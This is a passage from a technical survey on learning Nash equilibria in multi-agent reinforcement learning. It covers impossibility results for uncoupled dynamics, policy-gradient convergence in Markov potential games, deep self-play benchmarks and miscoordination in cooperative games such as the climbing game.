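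A second theorem, from 2006, allows randomness. Each agent's next action may depend only on its own payoffs and the last joint action, and play must eventually settle on a deterministic Nash equilibrium whenever one exists. A three-by-three game shows why this is impossible:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Agent 1: B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
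| Agent 1: C | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

As before, an agent already playing a best response must repeat its action, because the other agent's payoffs could make the current joint action the only equilibrium. The only deterministic equilibrium here is (C, C). At every other joint action, exactly one agent is playing a best response, so at most one agent moves. Play could therefore reach (C, C) only from a joint action where one agent already plays C. At (A, C), agent 1 would have to move, but it already gets its highest payoff and stays. The other cases are similar, so play that starts elsewhere never reaches (C, C).

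*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that rules be uncoupled. It proves that in some games, no continuous, deterministic rule without memory makes the Nash equilibria exactly the points where long-run behaviour can settle or recur. This holds even for rules designed centrally with full knowledge of the game. Recurrent points here include those the system would revisit if arbitrarily small errors nudged it along the way.

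The proof uses a game with three actions per player whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. If the loop attracted every starting point, topology would require it to have the same basic shape as the whole strategy space, which is impossible because only the loop has a hole. Under any rule, some starting points must therefore lead to a cycle, lead to a point that is not an equilibrium, or be equilibria that the players abandon. The theorem does not rule out the last possibility occurring without the other two, so a rule could still bring every starting point to some equilibrium while making players leave other equilibria.

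Games with such loops are rare. For any nondegenerate game, which has only isolated equilibria, Milionis and colleagues gave a rule that converges to an equilibrium. The players pick one equilibrium in advance and move straight toward it at a speed proportional to their current exploitability, stopping if they reach another equilibrium on the way. But they must first compute an equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete for two players.

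Milionis and colleagues also proved a version for approximate equilibria, with an approximation error of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It holds for a set of games with positive volume, so these games are not rare coincidences. But it requires the recurrent points to be exactly the approximate equilibria. Many of these games are nondegenerate, and the straight-line rule still reaches an exact equilibrium in those.

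The remaining obstacle may be computational. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if every game has a Nash-convergent rule whose individual steps are easy to compute, then P = PPAD, which would make Nash equilibria easy to compute in general.

### Random search and local convergence

The 2006 theorem no longer applies if agents remember one more round. Hart and Mas-Colell gave a rule in which an agent repeats its action if the last two joint actions were the same and its action was a best response. Otherwise, it chooses an action at random. Play eventually hits a deterministic equilibrium twice in a row by chance, and then stays there.

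This random search can be very slow. If both agents keep choosing at random in the three-by-three game, they play (C, C) with probability 1/9 in each round, so playing it twice in a row takes about 90 rounds on average. With ten agents, five actions each and only one equilibrium, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁴ rounds.

Regret testing, which Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced in 2006, extends the idea to mixed strategies. An agent keeps its mixed strategy for a long block of rounds and occasionally tries other actions. If one does noticeably better, the agent draws a new strategy at random. With suitable settings, the agents spend most of the time near an equilibrium. If both agents in matching pennies drew their strategies uniformly, about one pair in 200 would have exploitability of at most 0.1. This fraction shrinks exponentially as the numbers of agents and actions grow.

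*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies a rule that needs no extra memory. Agents sometimes repeat their last action and otherwise play a best response to the last joint action. When there are many agents relative to the number of actions each has, the rule reaches a deterministic equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. The three-by-three game is therefore atypical, but the result doesn't cover games whose only equilibria are random.

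Convergence is also easier to guarantee if learning starts near a suitable equilibrium. In Chicken, a driver's expected payoff changes at a rate of 1 − 3d as the driver's own probability of daring increases, where d is the other driver's probability of daring. Suppose driver 1 dares with probability 0.9 and driver 2 with probability 0.1. With a step size of 0.05, gradient play moves them to (0.935, 0.015), then to (0.983, 0), and then to exactly (1, 0), where they stay. Near the random equilibrium, where both dare with probability 1/3, any difference between the two probabilities grows by 15 per cent per step, so the drivers move away from that equilibrium.

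Giannou and colleagues proved a general version for Markov games in 2022. If policy gradient starts close enough to an equilibrium that satisfies a second-order stability condition, it converges to that equilibrium with high probability. With gradients estimated from sampled episodes, its squared distance from the equilibrium falls as 1/√n after n episodes. Near strict deterministic equilibria, where any deviation lowers the deviating agent's return, policy gradient reaches the equilibrium in a finite number of steps, as in Chicken. The theorem doesn't cover how learning gets close to an equilibrium.

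Random equilibria are usually not stable in this sense. Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that, in almost all one-state games, a large family of no-regret methods, including multiplicative weights, cannot be locally stable at any random equilibrium. The equilibrium of matching pennies is one example, so even zero-sum games with random equilibria need methods such as optimism or regularisation.

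### Deep self-play with hidden moves

With neural networks, the convergence theorems no longer apply directly, so researchers test algorithms by measuring exploitability. For years, many assumed that ordinary policy gradient methods would cycle in games with hidden moves, and built more complicated algorithms instead. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five two-player games: a version of liar's dice and two versions each of noughts and crosses and three-by-three Hex in which players don't see each other's moves. Players take turns in these games, but moves stay hidden for longer than in a simultaneous game. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish, but is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

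The comparison covered seven algorithms. Three were generic policy gradient methods: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the related phasic policy gradient (PPG), and MMD. The others were R-NaD, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), policy-space response oracles (PSRO) and ESCHER. NFSP trains best responses to average past play, PSRO trains them against mixtures of earlier policies, and ESCHER adapts a regret-minimising method from poker.

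For each game and algorithm, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 sets of hyperparameters with three random seeds each, then retrained the best five sets with ten new seeds. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each, using more than 345,000 hours of processor time. The three generic methods performed about equally well, and none of the other four outperformed them. R-NaD and NFSP matched them in some cases, PSRO did so only occasionally, and ESCHER never came close.

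Exploitability here is the average payoff of a worst-case opponent that plays each side half the time. A value of 1 means that it wins every game, while 0.2 means that it wins 60 per cent if there are no draws. These are some of the values for two of the games:

| Method | Hidden noughts and crosses | Hidden Hex, abrupt rules |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, 10 million steps | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| PSRO, 10th percentile of settings | 0.79 | 0.75 |
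| PSRO, median setting | 0.99 | 1 |
| Fictitious play with full tables | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Discounted regret minimisation with full tables | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |

In the abrupt version of Hex, players lose their turn if they choose an occupied cell. The MMD values are approximate and come from runs used to check the implementation. Both table-based methods had access to the whole game and ran for 512 iterations. Policy gradient did well compared with other deep learning methods, but its policies were still hundreds of times more exploitable than the best table-based solutions.

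The amount of regularisation mattered greatly. Policy gradient did best on average with an entropy coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, where the coefficient is the weight on the entropy bonus. Popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01, which may explain why earlier studies found PPO so weak. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are similar, that they tested only one algorithm from each competing family, and that longer training or other settings might change the ranking.

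Later work has improved on these baselines. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, identified a source of noise that persists when equilibrium policies are random. PPO judges an action partly by the rewards that follow it, and those rewards depend on the other agent's random choices. In a game of matching pennies where agent 1 moves first but its move stays hidden, agent 2 might play heads and tails equally often. Agent 1's expected payoff from heads is then zero, but the payoff it observes is always 1 or −1, depending on agent 2's draw. This noise fades when nothing is hidden, because policies then tend to become deterministic, but with hidden moves it remains even if the value estimates are perfect.

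Their algorithm reduces the noise by averaging over possible later actions, weighted by their probabilities, instead of relying on the actions sampled. In three of Rudolph and colleagues' games, its exploitability was at least 15 per cent lower than that of tuned versions of PPO, MMD and other policy gradient methods, though it used about 5 per cent more computation. Each algorithm trained on about four million games per run, with five random seeds. In two-player no-limit poker, it narrowly beat Slumbot, a strong poker program, by 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands. As with PPO, no general theorem guarantees that the algorithm converges when it uses neural networks.

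Another improvement changes the magnet, pulling the policy towards a moving average of itself instead of a uniform policy. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maidment and colleagues reduced exploitability in several games this way. Lanier and colleagues used the method in games that are hard to explore because players have to cross a grid to carry out each choice. Starting some training games from positions in recorded play lowered exploitability for the same amount of computing. But in games with hidden information, such starts can change what players should believe about each other, and so change the equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues reduced this bias by including the kind of start in the network's input.

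When real interactions are hard to collect, agents can also train partly inside a learned model of the game. Holeček and Lisý found that this substantially reduced the real interactions needed early in training across five games. The model needs both players' actions as input. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with doubled rewards whenever either player chose paper, a model given both actions learned the payoffs perfectly, but a model given only one player's actions became less accurate during training than it had been at the start, because it could not separate the rules of the game from the opponent's changing policy.

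## Games whose incentives follow a single function

In some games, even simple independent learners settle at an equilibrium. In a potential game, when one agent changes its behaviour alone, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Any agent's improvement therefore raises the same function, whereas in matching pennies each agent's improvement gives the other a reason to change.

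### Two drivers and two routes

Two drivers each choose route A or route B without seeing the other's choice. A driver alone on a route gets a reward of 1, and if both choose the same route, each gets 0.4.

| | Driver 2: A | Driver 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1: A | 0.4, 0.4 | 1, 1 |
| Driver 1: B | 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

To build the potential φ, add up what each route would pay its users if they joined it one at a time. When the drivers share a route, the first to join would get 1 and the second 0.4, so φ = 1.4. When they split, φ = 1 + 1 = 2. A driver who leaves a shared route gains 0.6, and φ also rises by 0.6. In general, φ is a potential if, for every agent i and every change of action from aᵢ to aᵢ′,

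φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

These two drivers always receive the same payoff, but a potential can also exist when payoffs differ. Suppose route B gives a payoff of 0.8 to a lone user and 0.3 to each of two, so each driver would rather be alone on A. The same rule gives φ = 1.4 if both take A, 1.1 if both take B and 1.8 if they split, and the change in φ when one driver switches routes again equals that driver's change in payoff. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that the rule gives a potential for any number of agents and routes, as long as a route's payoff depends only on how many agents use it.

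A joint action that maximises the potential φ is a Nash equilibrium, because a profitable deviation would raise φ above its maximum. Every finite potential game therefore has a deterministic equilibrium. Matching pennies has no deterministic equilibrium, so it is not a potential game.

### Acting at once and updating at once

Suppose both drivers start on route A, and after each round both switch to the best response to the other's last choice. Both move to B, end up sharing again, and move back to A. They repeat this forever and earn 0.4 per round. If they update in turn instead, driver 1 moves to B, driver 2 has no reason to leave A, and both earn 1 from then on. The drivers choose their routes simultaneously in both cases, so the cycle comes from simultaneous updating rather than simultaneous action.

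Updating in turn converges in every finite potential game, because each improving switch raises φ and the number of joint actions is finite. It requires the agents to agree on an order. Some deep learning methods described in a later section also update agents one after another.

Small steps break the cycle without any schedule. If both drivers shift probability δ from A to B, the expected value of φ rises by 1.2δ − 1.2δ². The first term is the sum of what each driver would gain by moving alone, and the second is the loss from both moving at once. The increase is 0.108 at δ = 0.1 and zero at δ = 1, where the two terms cancel.

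In gradient play, let p and q be the drivers' probabilities of choosing A. With a step size of 0.1, the simultaneous updates are

p ← p + 0.06(1 − 2q), q ← q + 0.06(1 − 2p),

with results outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearer end. From p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, ten updates take the drivers to about 0.75 and 0.44. After 21 updates they reach exactly 1 and 0, and they stay there.

Each update multiplies the gap between p and q by 1.12 until one of them reaches 0 or 1. If the drivers start with equal probabilities, the gap stays at zero and both probabilities approach 1/2. Both drivers playing 1/2 is also a Nash equilibrium, but it gives each an expected payoff of only 0.7. Large steps bring back the original cycle. With a step size of 2, drivers who start at 0.95 and 0.975 both overshoot to 0, then to 1, and keep alternating.

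### Potentials in Markov games

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extended the definition to games with states. A Markov game is a Markov potential game if there is a function Φ(s; π) such that, for every state s, every agent i and every change of policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′,

Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

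In a potential game, each agent's expected return is the sum of Φ, a function of the joint policy that is the same for all agents, and a term that the agent's own policy cannot affect. Every team game is a potential game, with the shared return as Φ.

A Markov potential game always has a deterministic stationary equilibrium. In principle, one can be found by starting from a joint policy that maximises Φ and replacing each agent's policy in turn with a deterministic best response. Each agent was already playing a best response, so every replacement leaves Φ at its maximum. The turn-taking game of Zinkevich and colleagues has no deterministic stationary equilibrium, so it is not a Markov potential game.

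The condition concerns long-run returns, so it is not enough for the immediate rewards in each state to have a potential. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states, 0 and 1. In state 0, agent 1 receives 2 and agent 2 receives nothing, and in state 1 the rewards are reversed. The agents' actions do not affect these rewards, so each state's rewards trivially have a potential. But the state stays the same if the agents' actions match and switches if they differ, and agent 1 wants to be in state 0 while agent 2 wants to be in state 1.

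At γ = 0.9, both agents mix equally in equilibrium, and an agent's return is 11 from the state it prefers and 9 from the other. The stage game in state 0 is:

| | Agent 2: 0 | Agent 2: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: 0 | 11.9, 8.1 | 10.1, 9.9 |
| Agent 1: 1 | 10.1, 9.9 | 11.9, 8.1 |

This is matching pennies with different numbers. No deterministic policies are in equilibrium, so the game has no potential.

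An exact potential can also fail to exist when the agents agree about which states are good. Suppose two players repeat Battle of the Sexes as long as both choose A, and the game ends after any other outcome. With γ = 1/2, always choosing A together is worth 4 to player 1 and 2 to player 2. From there, player 1 switches to B, then player 2 switches to B, then player 1 returns to A, and finally player 2 returns to A. The player making each change gains −4, 2, −1 and 2 respectively, for a total of −1. If the game had an exact potential, these gains would sum to zero, because the players end with the policies they started with. The gains from the same changes do sum to zero when the game is played only once. In the repeated game, each player's policy affects how long play lasts, which scales the players' different payoffs by a common factor.

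This game can still have a single function that moves in the same direction as an agent's return whenever that agent alone changes its policy, although not by the same amount. Leonardos and colleagues call such games ordinal Markov potential games and show that policy gradient still converges in them, but do not give a convergence rate.

The known sufficient conditions all limit how transitions interact with rewards. If the immediate rewards in every state have a potential, any of these is enough:

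- **Transitions that ignore actions.** The next state may depend on the current state but not on what the agents do.
- **Leftover rewards beyond an agent's influence.** Each agent's reward is the common potential plus a leftover term that depends on the others' actions. The agent's own policy must not affect the expected discounted sum of its leftover terms.
- **Separate local states.** Each agent moves only its own part of the state, and the same reward potential also matches the change in an agent's reward when its local state changes. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, rely on this condition.

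None of these conditions is necessary. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game where the agents first face a zero-sum choice and then, one step later, each receive the reward the other got in the first step, scaled up to cancel the discounting. Both agents earn the same discounted total over the two steps, so their long-run interests agree even though the first state on its own is purely competitive.

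### Why independent policy gradient converges

In independent policy gradient, all agents update at once, each following the gradient of its own expected return. Leonardos and colleagues proved that this method reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium of any Markov potential game.

Each agent's return differs from Φ only by a term that its own policy doesn't affect, so its return and Φ have the same gradient with respect to that policy. Together, the agents' separate updates therefore form one step of gradient ascent on Φ, even if no agent knows that Φ exists.

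The gradient of the potential function Φ changes by at most β times the change in the joint policy, where β = 2nγA/(1 − γ)³, n is the number of agents, γ is the discount factor and A is the largest number of actions any agent has. With a step size of 1/β, each update raises Φ by at least 1/(2β) times the squared distance the joint policy moves. Since Φ is bounded above, these moves must eventually become small.

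**A single agent's problem has no suboptimal local maxima.** If the agents' policies barely move in an update, no agent can gain much from a small change to its own policy. This also limits the gain from large changes, which isn't true of optimization problems in general. When the others' policies are fixed, each agent faces an MDP, and MDPs satisfy gradient domination, meaning that the gain from switching to the best policy is at most a constant times the largest gain that the gradient predicts. So if every agent's predicted gain is small, the joint policy is close to a Nash equilibrium.

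Gradient domination holds for each agent separately, but not jointly. In the two-route game, neither driver can gain by moving alone from p = q = 1/2, but both would gain if one moved towards A and the other towards B. The theorem therefore guarantees an equilibrium, but not the joint policy with the highest Φ.

The constant in the third step depends on exploration, measured by the distribution mismatch coefficient D. D is the largest ratio, over all joint policies and states, of how often a policy visits a state to how likely play is to start there. If all S states are equally likely starting points, D is at most S. If play never starts in some reachable state, D is infinite and the guarantee gives no useful bound.

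### Rates, exploration and samples

Plain policy gradient learns slowly in rarely visited states, because it multiplies each state's update by how often play visits it. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, removed this factor, so each agent adjusts its policy directly by the values of its actions. The combined update is then no longer gradient ascent on Φ, so they had to separately bound the interference between agents, such as the −1.2δ² in the two-route game. But their exploration constant is at most the number of states, even if play always starts in the same state.

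In the table, C is the range of Φ, and κ is a version of D that compares visits with the most favourable distribution instead of the starting one. The table omits numerical constants.

| Result | Feedback | Cost of accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | exact gradients | nASD²C/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) updates |
| Ding and colleagues | exact action values | nA min(D, S)⁴C/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) updates |
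| Ding and colleagues, team games | exact action values | nAκ/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) updates |
| Leonardos and colleagues | sampled play | order 1/ε⁶ updates |
| Ding and colleagues | sampled play | order 1/ε⁵ samples |

As with V-learning, none of these bounds depends on the number of joint actions, and the first three grow only with nA. The other factors can still be large. With two agents, two actions each, ten equally likely starting states, γ = 0.9, C = 10 and ε = 0.1, the first bound is about 6 × 10¹² updates, including constants. For a team game of the same size, the third bound is about 4 × 10⁷, excluding constants.

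Agents need many samples because they estimate their gradients from noisy returns and have to keep trying every action. Ding and colleagues' sampled version also works when each agent's action values are a weighted sum of known features, which allows infinitely many states. But its bound depends on D again, because agents get data only from the states they visit. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) reduces the number of samples to about 1/ε⁴ if agents can start a simulator in any state. If agents learn from ordinary play, the number is of order 1/ε⁵, as in Ding and colleagues' result.

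Most of these theorems bound the Nash regret, which is the largest gain any one agent could make by deviating, averaged over all updates. If this average is ε, at least one of the joint policies is an ε-approximate equilibrium, and at least half are 2ε-approximate equilibria. Barakat and colleagues also proved that, with exact gradients, the possible gain from deviating from the current policies goes to zero. Ding and colleagues combined optimistic updates with slowly changing value estimates in a method whose current policies converge in both two-player team games and two-player zero-sum games, even when the players don't know which kind they are playing.

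Natural policy gradient is multiplicative weights applied to each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is in the long run than the agent's current policy. In *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, Etesami (2026) credits Fox and colleagues with proving, without bounding how fast, that the agents' current policies converge under this method in Markov potential games with a constant learning rate. Sun and colleagues proved that order 1/ε updates are enough if agents know their exact values and the best action stays clearly better than the second best.

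*Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (2024) gives a method for agents that see only sampled costs. Its expected total Nash regret grows as T^(4/5) over T rounds, so the average per round falls as T^(−1/5), and halving that average takes 32 times as many rounds.

### Games that are nearly potential games

Few realistic games have an exact potential, and it is hard to check whether one exists. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore allows an error. When only one agent changes its policy in a Markov α-potential game, the change in the potential function Φ matches that agent's gain to within α, the smallest error that any suitable function can achieve.

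Every finite Markov game fits this definition for some α, so the definition is useful only when α is small. In matching pennies, the deviating player gains 2 at each step of a cycle through the four joint actions. Any function's changes around the cycle sum to zero, so its change must differ from the player's gain by at least 2 on some step. A constant function does equally well, so the potential gives no information about the game. In the repeated Battle of the Sexes above, the four gains sum to −1, so α is at least 1/4.

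A joint policy that maximises Φ from every state is an α-approximate Nash equilibrium. Guo and colleagues bounded α for two types of game:

- **Nearly shared rewards.** Each agent's reward is a team reward plus a personal term of size at most k. Their bound is α ≤ 2k/(1 − γ)², which is 2 for k = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. This is loose. The personal terms change any return by at most k/(1 − γ) = 0.1, so the team return itself matches every deviator's gain to within 0.2.
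- **Congestion with changing conditions.** Agents share resources such as roads, and total use affects what state comes next. The bound on α falls in proportion to the number of agents, because each has less influence on the transitions.

When n agents make independent gradient updates, the Nash regret after T updates is at most a constant times √(C/T + n²α). More training drives C/T to zero but leaves n²α unchanged. With ten agents and α = 0.01, n²α is 1, so the bound never falls below the constant, which grows with the numbers of agents, actions and states.

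Guo and colleagues also analysed an algorithm that updates one agent at a time. In each round, every agent calculates a smoothed best response in every state, but only the agent with the largest improvement changes its policy, and only in the state where that improvement occurs. The regret bound grows more slowly with the number of agents than the bound for simultaneous updates, but a central coordinator has to compare all possible improvements.

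These guarantees assume that agents can evaluate their actions exactly. Etesami proved bounds that hold with high probability when agents see only the state, their own actions and their own costs. In the episodic version, agents keep their policies fixed until every state has been visited a set number of times, then make a natural-gradient update that keeps every action's probability above a minimum. The part of the Nash regret due to limited data falls as T^(−1/4). In the fully online version, each agent updates its policy after every step, but only for the current state, and this part falls as T^(−2/15). Halving this part requires a T 16 times as large in the episodic version and about 181 times as large in the online version.

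Etesami's bounds do not contain D. Etesami instead assumes that, as long as agents keep trying all their actions, play reaches every state within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability. The bounds also include error terms that don't shrink as T grows. These account for α, biased estimates and how much one agent's action can change the next state. The last of these terms can remain even if the game has an exact potential.

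In congestion games whose resources change state independently, the lasting error terms depend on the strength of the dynamic coupling and vanish as the coupling goes to zero. Etesami applies the online method to job owners who choose among machines with varying queues and processing conditions. Each owner sees only its own delays, and the method needs no central scheduler.

### Hidden states and other objectives

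Jordan and Kamgarpour study agents that see only noisy observations of their own local states, so an agent's best action may depend on everything it has seen. They assume that each agent's actions affect only its own state, that the fully observed game has a potential, and that each new observation shrinks the difference between two beliefs about the state by at least a fixed fraction, so old information matters less over time.

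Under these assumptions, agents can base their policies on the last m observations and actions. For example, if beliefs move 30 per cent closer at each step, ten steps remove 97 per cent of any initial difference. Treating these recent histories as states gives a game that is nearly a potential game, in which independent learners can find an approximate equilibrium. The total complexity is quasi-polynomial. It does not grow exponentially with the number of agents, but it grows quickly with m. With three possible observations, two actions and m = 10, each agent has about 30 million possible histories.

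Potentials also help when agents maximise something other than a sum of rewards. In a convex Markov game, an agent's utility is a concave function of how often it visits each combination of state and action. For example, a robot exploring two rooms might maximise the entropy of its visits, which is 0.69 if it divides its time equally and 0 if it stays in one room. A fixed reward per room could not express this goal, because it would either always favour one room or make every division of time equally good.

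Barakat and colleagues extended these games so that an agent's utility can also depend on how often the others visit each state, as when a team of robots tries to cover an area evenly. At each update, an agent calculates how much a little more time in each state would add to its utility, and uses that amount as a temporary reward for the state. In the exploration example, the less-visited room gets the higher reward. Gradient domination still holds for each agent, so a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no agent's gradient points to an improvement.

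This equivalence holds without a potential function, but the convergence guarantees require one. When a potential function exists, gradient ascent needs on the order of 1/ε² updates, as in ordinary Markov potential games. Agents generally have to share estimates of how often they visit each state, unless each agent's utility depends only on its own visits.

### Slow learning and poor equilibria

A potential function rules out endless cycling when learning steps are small enough, but learning may still take a long time. Suppose two agents must press a button at the same time to open each of ten doors, and each agent starts by pressing with probability 1/2. The chance that they open all ten doors, each on the first attempt, is about one in a million. Plain policy gradient therefore barely changes their behaviour behind the last door, even if a change there would be very valuable.

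Updating in turn can be slow even with a single state. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar showed in 2004 that in some congestion games, every sequence of improving switches from certain starting points is exponentially long. Each switch may raise φ only slightly. Their result is consistent with the 1/ε² rates, which count the updates needed to reach an approximate equilibrium. Each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies that bound by 100.

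The equilibrium may also be a poor one, because the potential measures the agents' incentives to deviate rather than their welfare. Suppose two fishing crews can each hold back or overfish. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both overfish. If only one overfishes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The potential is 0 when both hold back, 2 when one overfishes and 3 when both do. Independent learners that climb the potential end up both overfishing, which is the only equilibrium, and each gets 1 instead of 3. The potential and the outcome would be the same if each crew got 1,000 when both held back and a crew overfishing alone got 1,002. When a game has several equilibria, as a later section discusses, gradient ascent may also settle at one of the worse ones.

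## Why agents with one shared reward still miscoordinate

Because all agents in a team game share one reward, a central learner can treat the game as an ordinary MDP over joint actions. But agents that choose their actions separately can fail even in games with only nine joint actions. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating the team as one agent gives the right optimal value but does not determine which of several optimal joint actions each agent will aim for.

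Agents that share a reward can fail to coordinate when several joint actions are equally good. They can also fail when only one joint action is optimal, if an agent's part in it earns little until its partner has learned the other part. Researchers can test the two causes separately in small games.

### Ties between optimal joint actions

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the penalty game. Each entry in the game's payoff matrix is the reward both agents receive, and the penalty k is zero or negative.

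| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent 1: b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1: c | k | 0 | 10 |

Both (a, a) and (c, c) are optimal, so an agent that knows the whole table still can't tell whether to choose a or c. If each agent picks one of the two at random, their expected reward is (10 + k)/2, which is 5 for k = 0 and −45 for k = −100. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) note in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that having several optima does not by itself cause miscoordination. With k = 10, every combination of a and c would be optimal, so the agents would not need to coordinate their choice between them.

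Repeated play usually breaks ties between equally good joint actions. Claus and Boutilier tested this on a game with two actions, where both agents receive 10 if their actions match and 0 if they don't. If both agents always explore uniformly, each action has an average reward of 5 and neither agent learns a preference. But if the agents increasingly favour the action with the higher estimate, a chance difference can lead them to coordinate. When one agent happens to play the first action slightly more often, that action also gives the other agent a higher average reward. The agents coordinated within about 50 rounds, and reached each of the two optima in about half of the trials.

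Claus and Boutilier found that seeing the partner's actions helped agents coordinate only a little. They compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which store a value for every joint action and estimate the partner's action probabilities from past play. A joint-action learner evaluates each of its own actions by averaging the stored values over those probabilities. This gives nearly the same number that an independent learner gets by averaging its own rewards.

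When k = 0, ties are the only difficulty, but a large penalty adds the other cause of failure. Against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, a and c each have an expected reward of (10 + k)/3, while b has 2/3. If k is below −8, b looks best, although (b, b) gives a reward of only 2.

### Relative overgeneralisation

Claus and Boutilier's climbing game has a single optimum, (a, a), so ties play no part in it:

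| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If agent 2 chooses uniformly, agent 1's actions are worth −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. If agent 1 chooses uniformly, agent 2's are worth −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore start by preferring c. This is relative overgeneralisation: an agent prefers a safe action because it does better on average against an untrained partner, although another action belongs to the best joint action. (Risk dominance, a related idea from game theory, appears in a later section.)

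An action that is part of the best joint choice can look slightly worse than the alternatives when the partner acts randomly. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which two agents each have three actions. They get a reward of 3 if both choose A and −6 if only one does. If the reward for all other outcomes is 0, A is the better choice only when the partner chooses it with probability above 2/5. A uniformly random partner chooses it with probability 1/3, so the expected reward is −3 for A and −2 for each alternative.

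Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, observe that the problem needs at least three actions per agent, and suggest that this is why small test games often missed it. Suppose two agents each have only actions A and B, and (A, A) is optimal. For the problem to arise, both would have to prefer B against a uniformly random partner, so r(A, A) + r(A, B) < r(B, A) + r(B, B) and r(A, A) + r(B, A) < r(A, B) + r(B, B). Adding these gives r(A, A) < r(B, B), which contradicts the optimality of (A, A).

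Agents that share a reward can miscoordinate even when there are only three of them with two actions each. Suppose three movers receive a shared reward of 10 if they all lift a piano, −30 if only two lift and drop it, and 0 otherwise. If the other two each lift with probability 1/2, a mover's expected reward is −12.5 for lifting and −7.5 for standing back.

### Why the climb stops at 7

Both agents in the climbing game first settle on c, for a reward of 5, but this is not an equilibrium. If agent 1 keeps exploring, it finds that playing b against c gives 6 and switches. Agent 2 then finds that playing b against b gives 7 and switches too. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same climb from c to b.

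At (b, b), an agent that tries a alone gets −30. Suppose each agent plays b 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. When agent 1 tries a, agent 2 plays a 1 time in 30 and b 28 times in 30. Action a is therefore worth about −27.6 to agent 1, compared with 5.7 for b. If agent 2 only ever plays a or b, a is better than b for agent 1 only when agent 2 plays a more than 47 per cent of the time.

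More exploration doesn't easily solve this, and it becomes more disruptive as the team grows. If n agents each explore with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten agents and ε = 0.05, that happens in 40 per cent of rounds, so an agent following a good policy often gets a poor reward because another agent was exploring.

Claus and Boutilier stated a convergence theorem for both kinds of learner. If the usual conditions for Q-learning hold and the agents explore less and less, the probability that they play a deterministic equilibrium approaches 1. That equilibrium may not be the best one, and in the climbing game it can be (b, b). Convergence can also be slow, because each switch along the way depends on exploration, which becomes rarer. Theorems on potential games also guarantee an equilibrium but not the best one.

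The trap depends on the agents choosing simultaneously. If agent 2 could see agent 1's action first, it would learn to choose the same action. Actions a, b and c would then be worth 11, 7 and 5 to agent 1, so agent 1 would choose a.

### Optimistic Q-learning

Agents that train together can use factored values, sequential updates or policies that depend on teammates' actions, which the next section covers. Independent learners can't use these methods, but they can change how they learn from good and bad results.

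Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed that each agent ignore every result worse than its current estimate. Their method, distributed Q-learning, uses the update

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max { Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), r + γ maxᵤ Qᵢ(s′, u) },

where the inner maximum is over agent i's own actions u. Each estimate becomes the best return that an action can bring if the other agents cooperate perfectly. In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates rise to 11, 7 and 5, and agent 2's to 11, 7 and 6. Both choose a. They need to play (a, a) only once to learn its value, and if both explore uniformly this happens in one round in nine on average.

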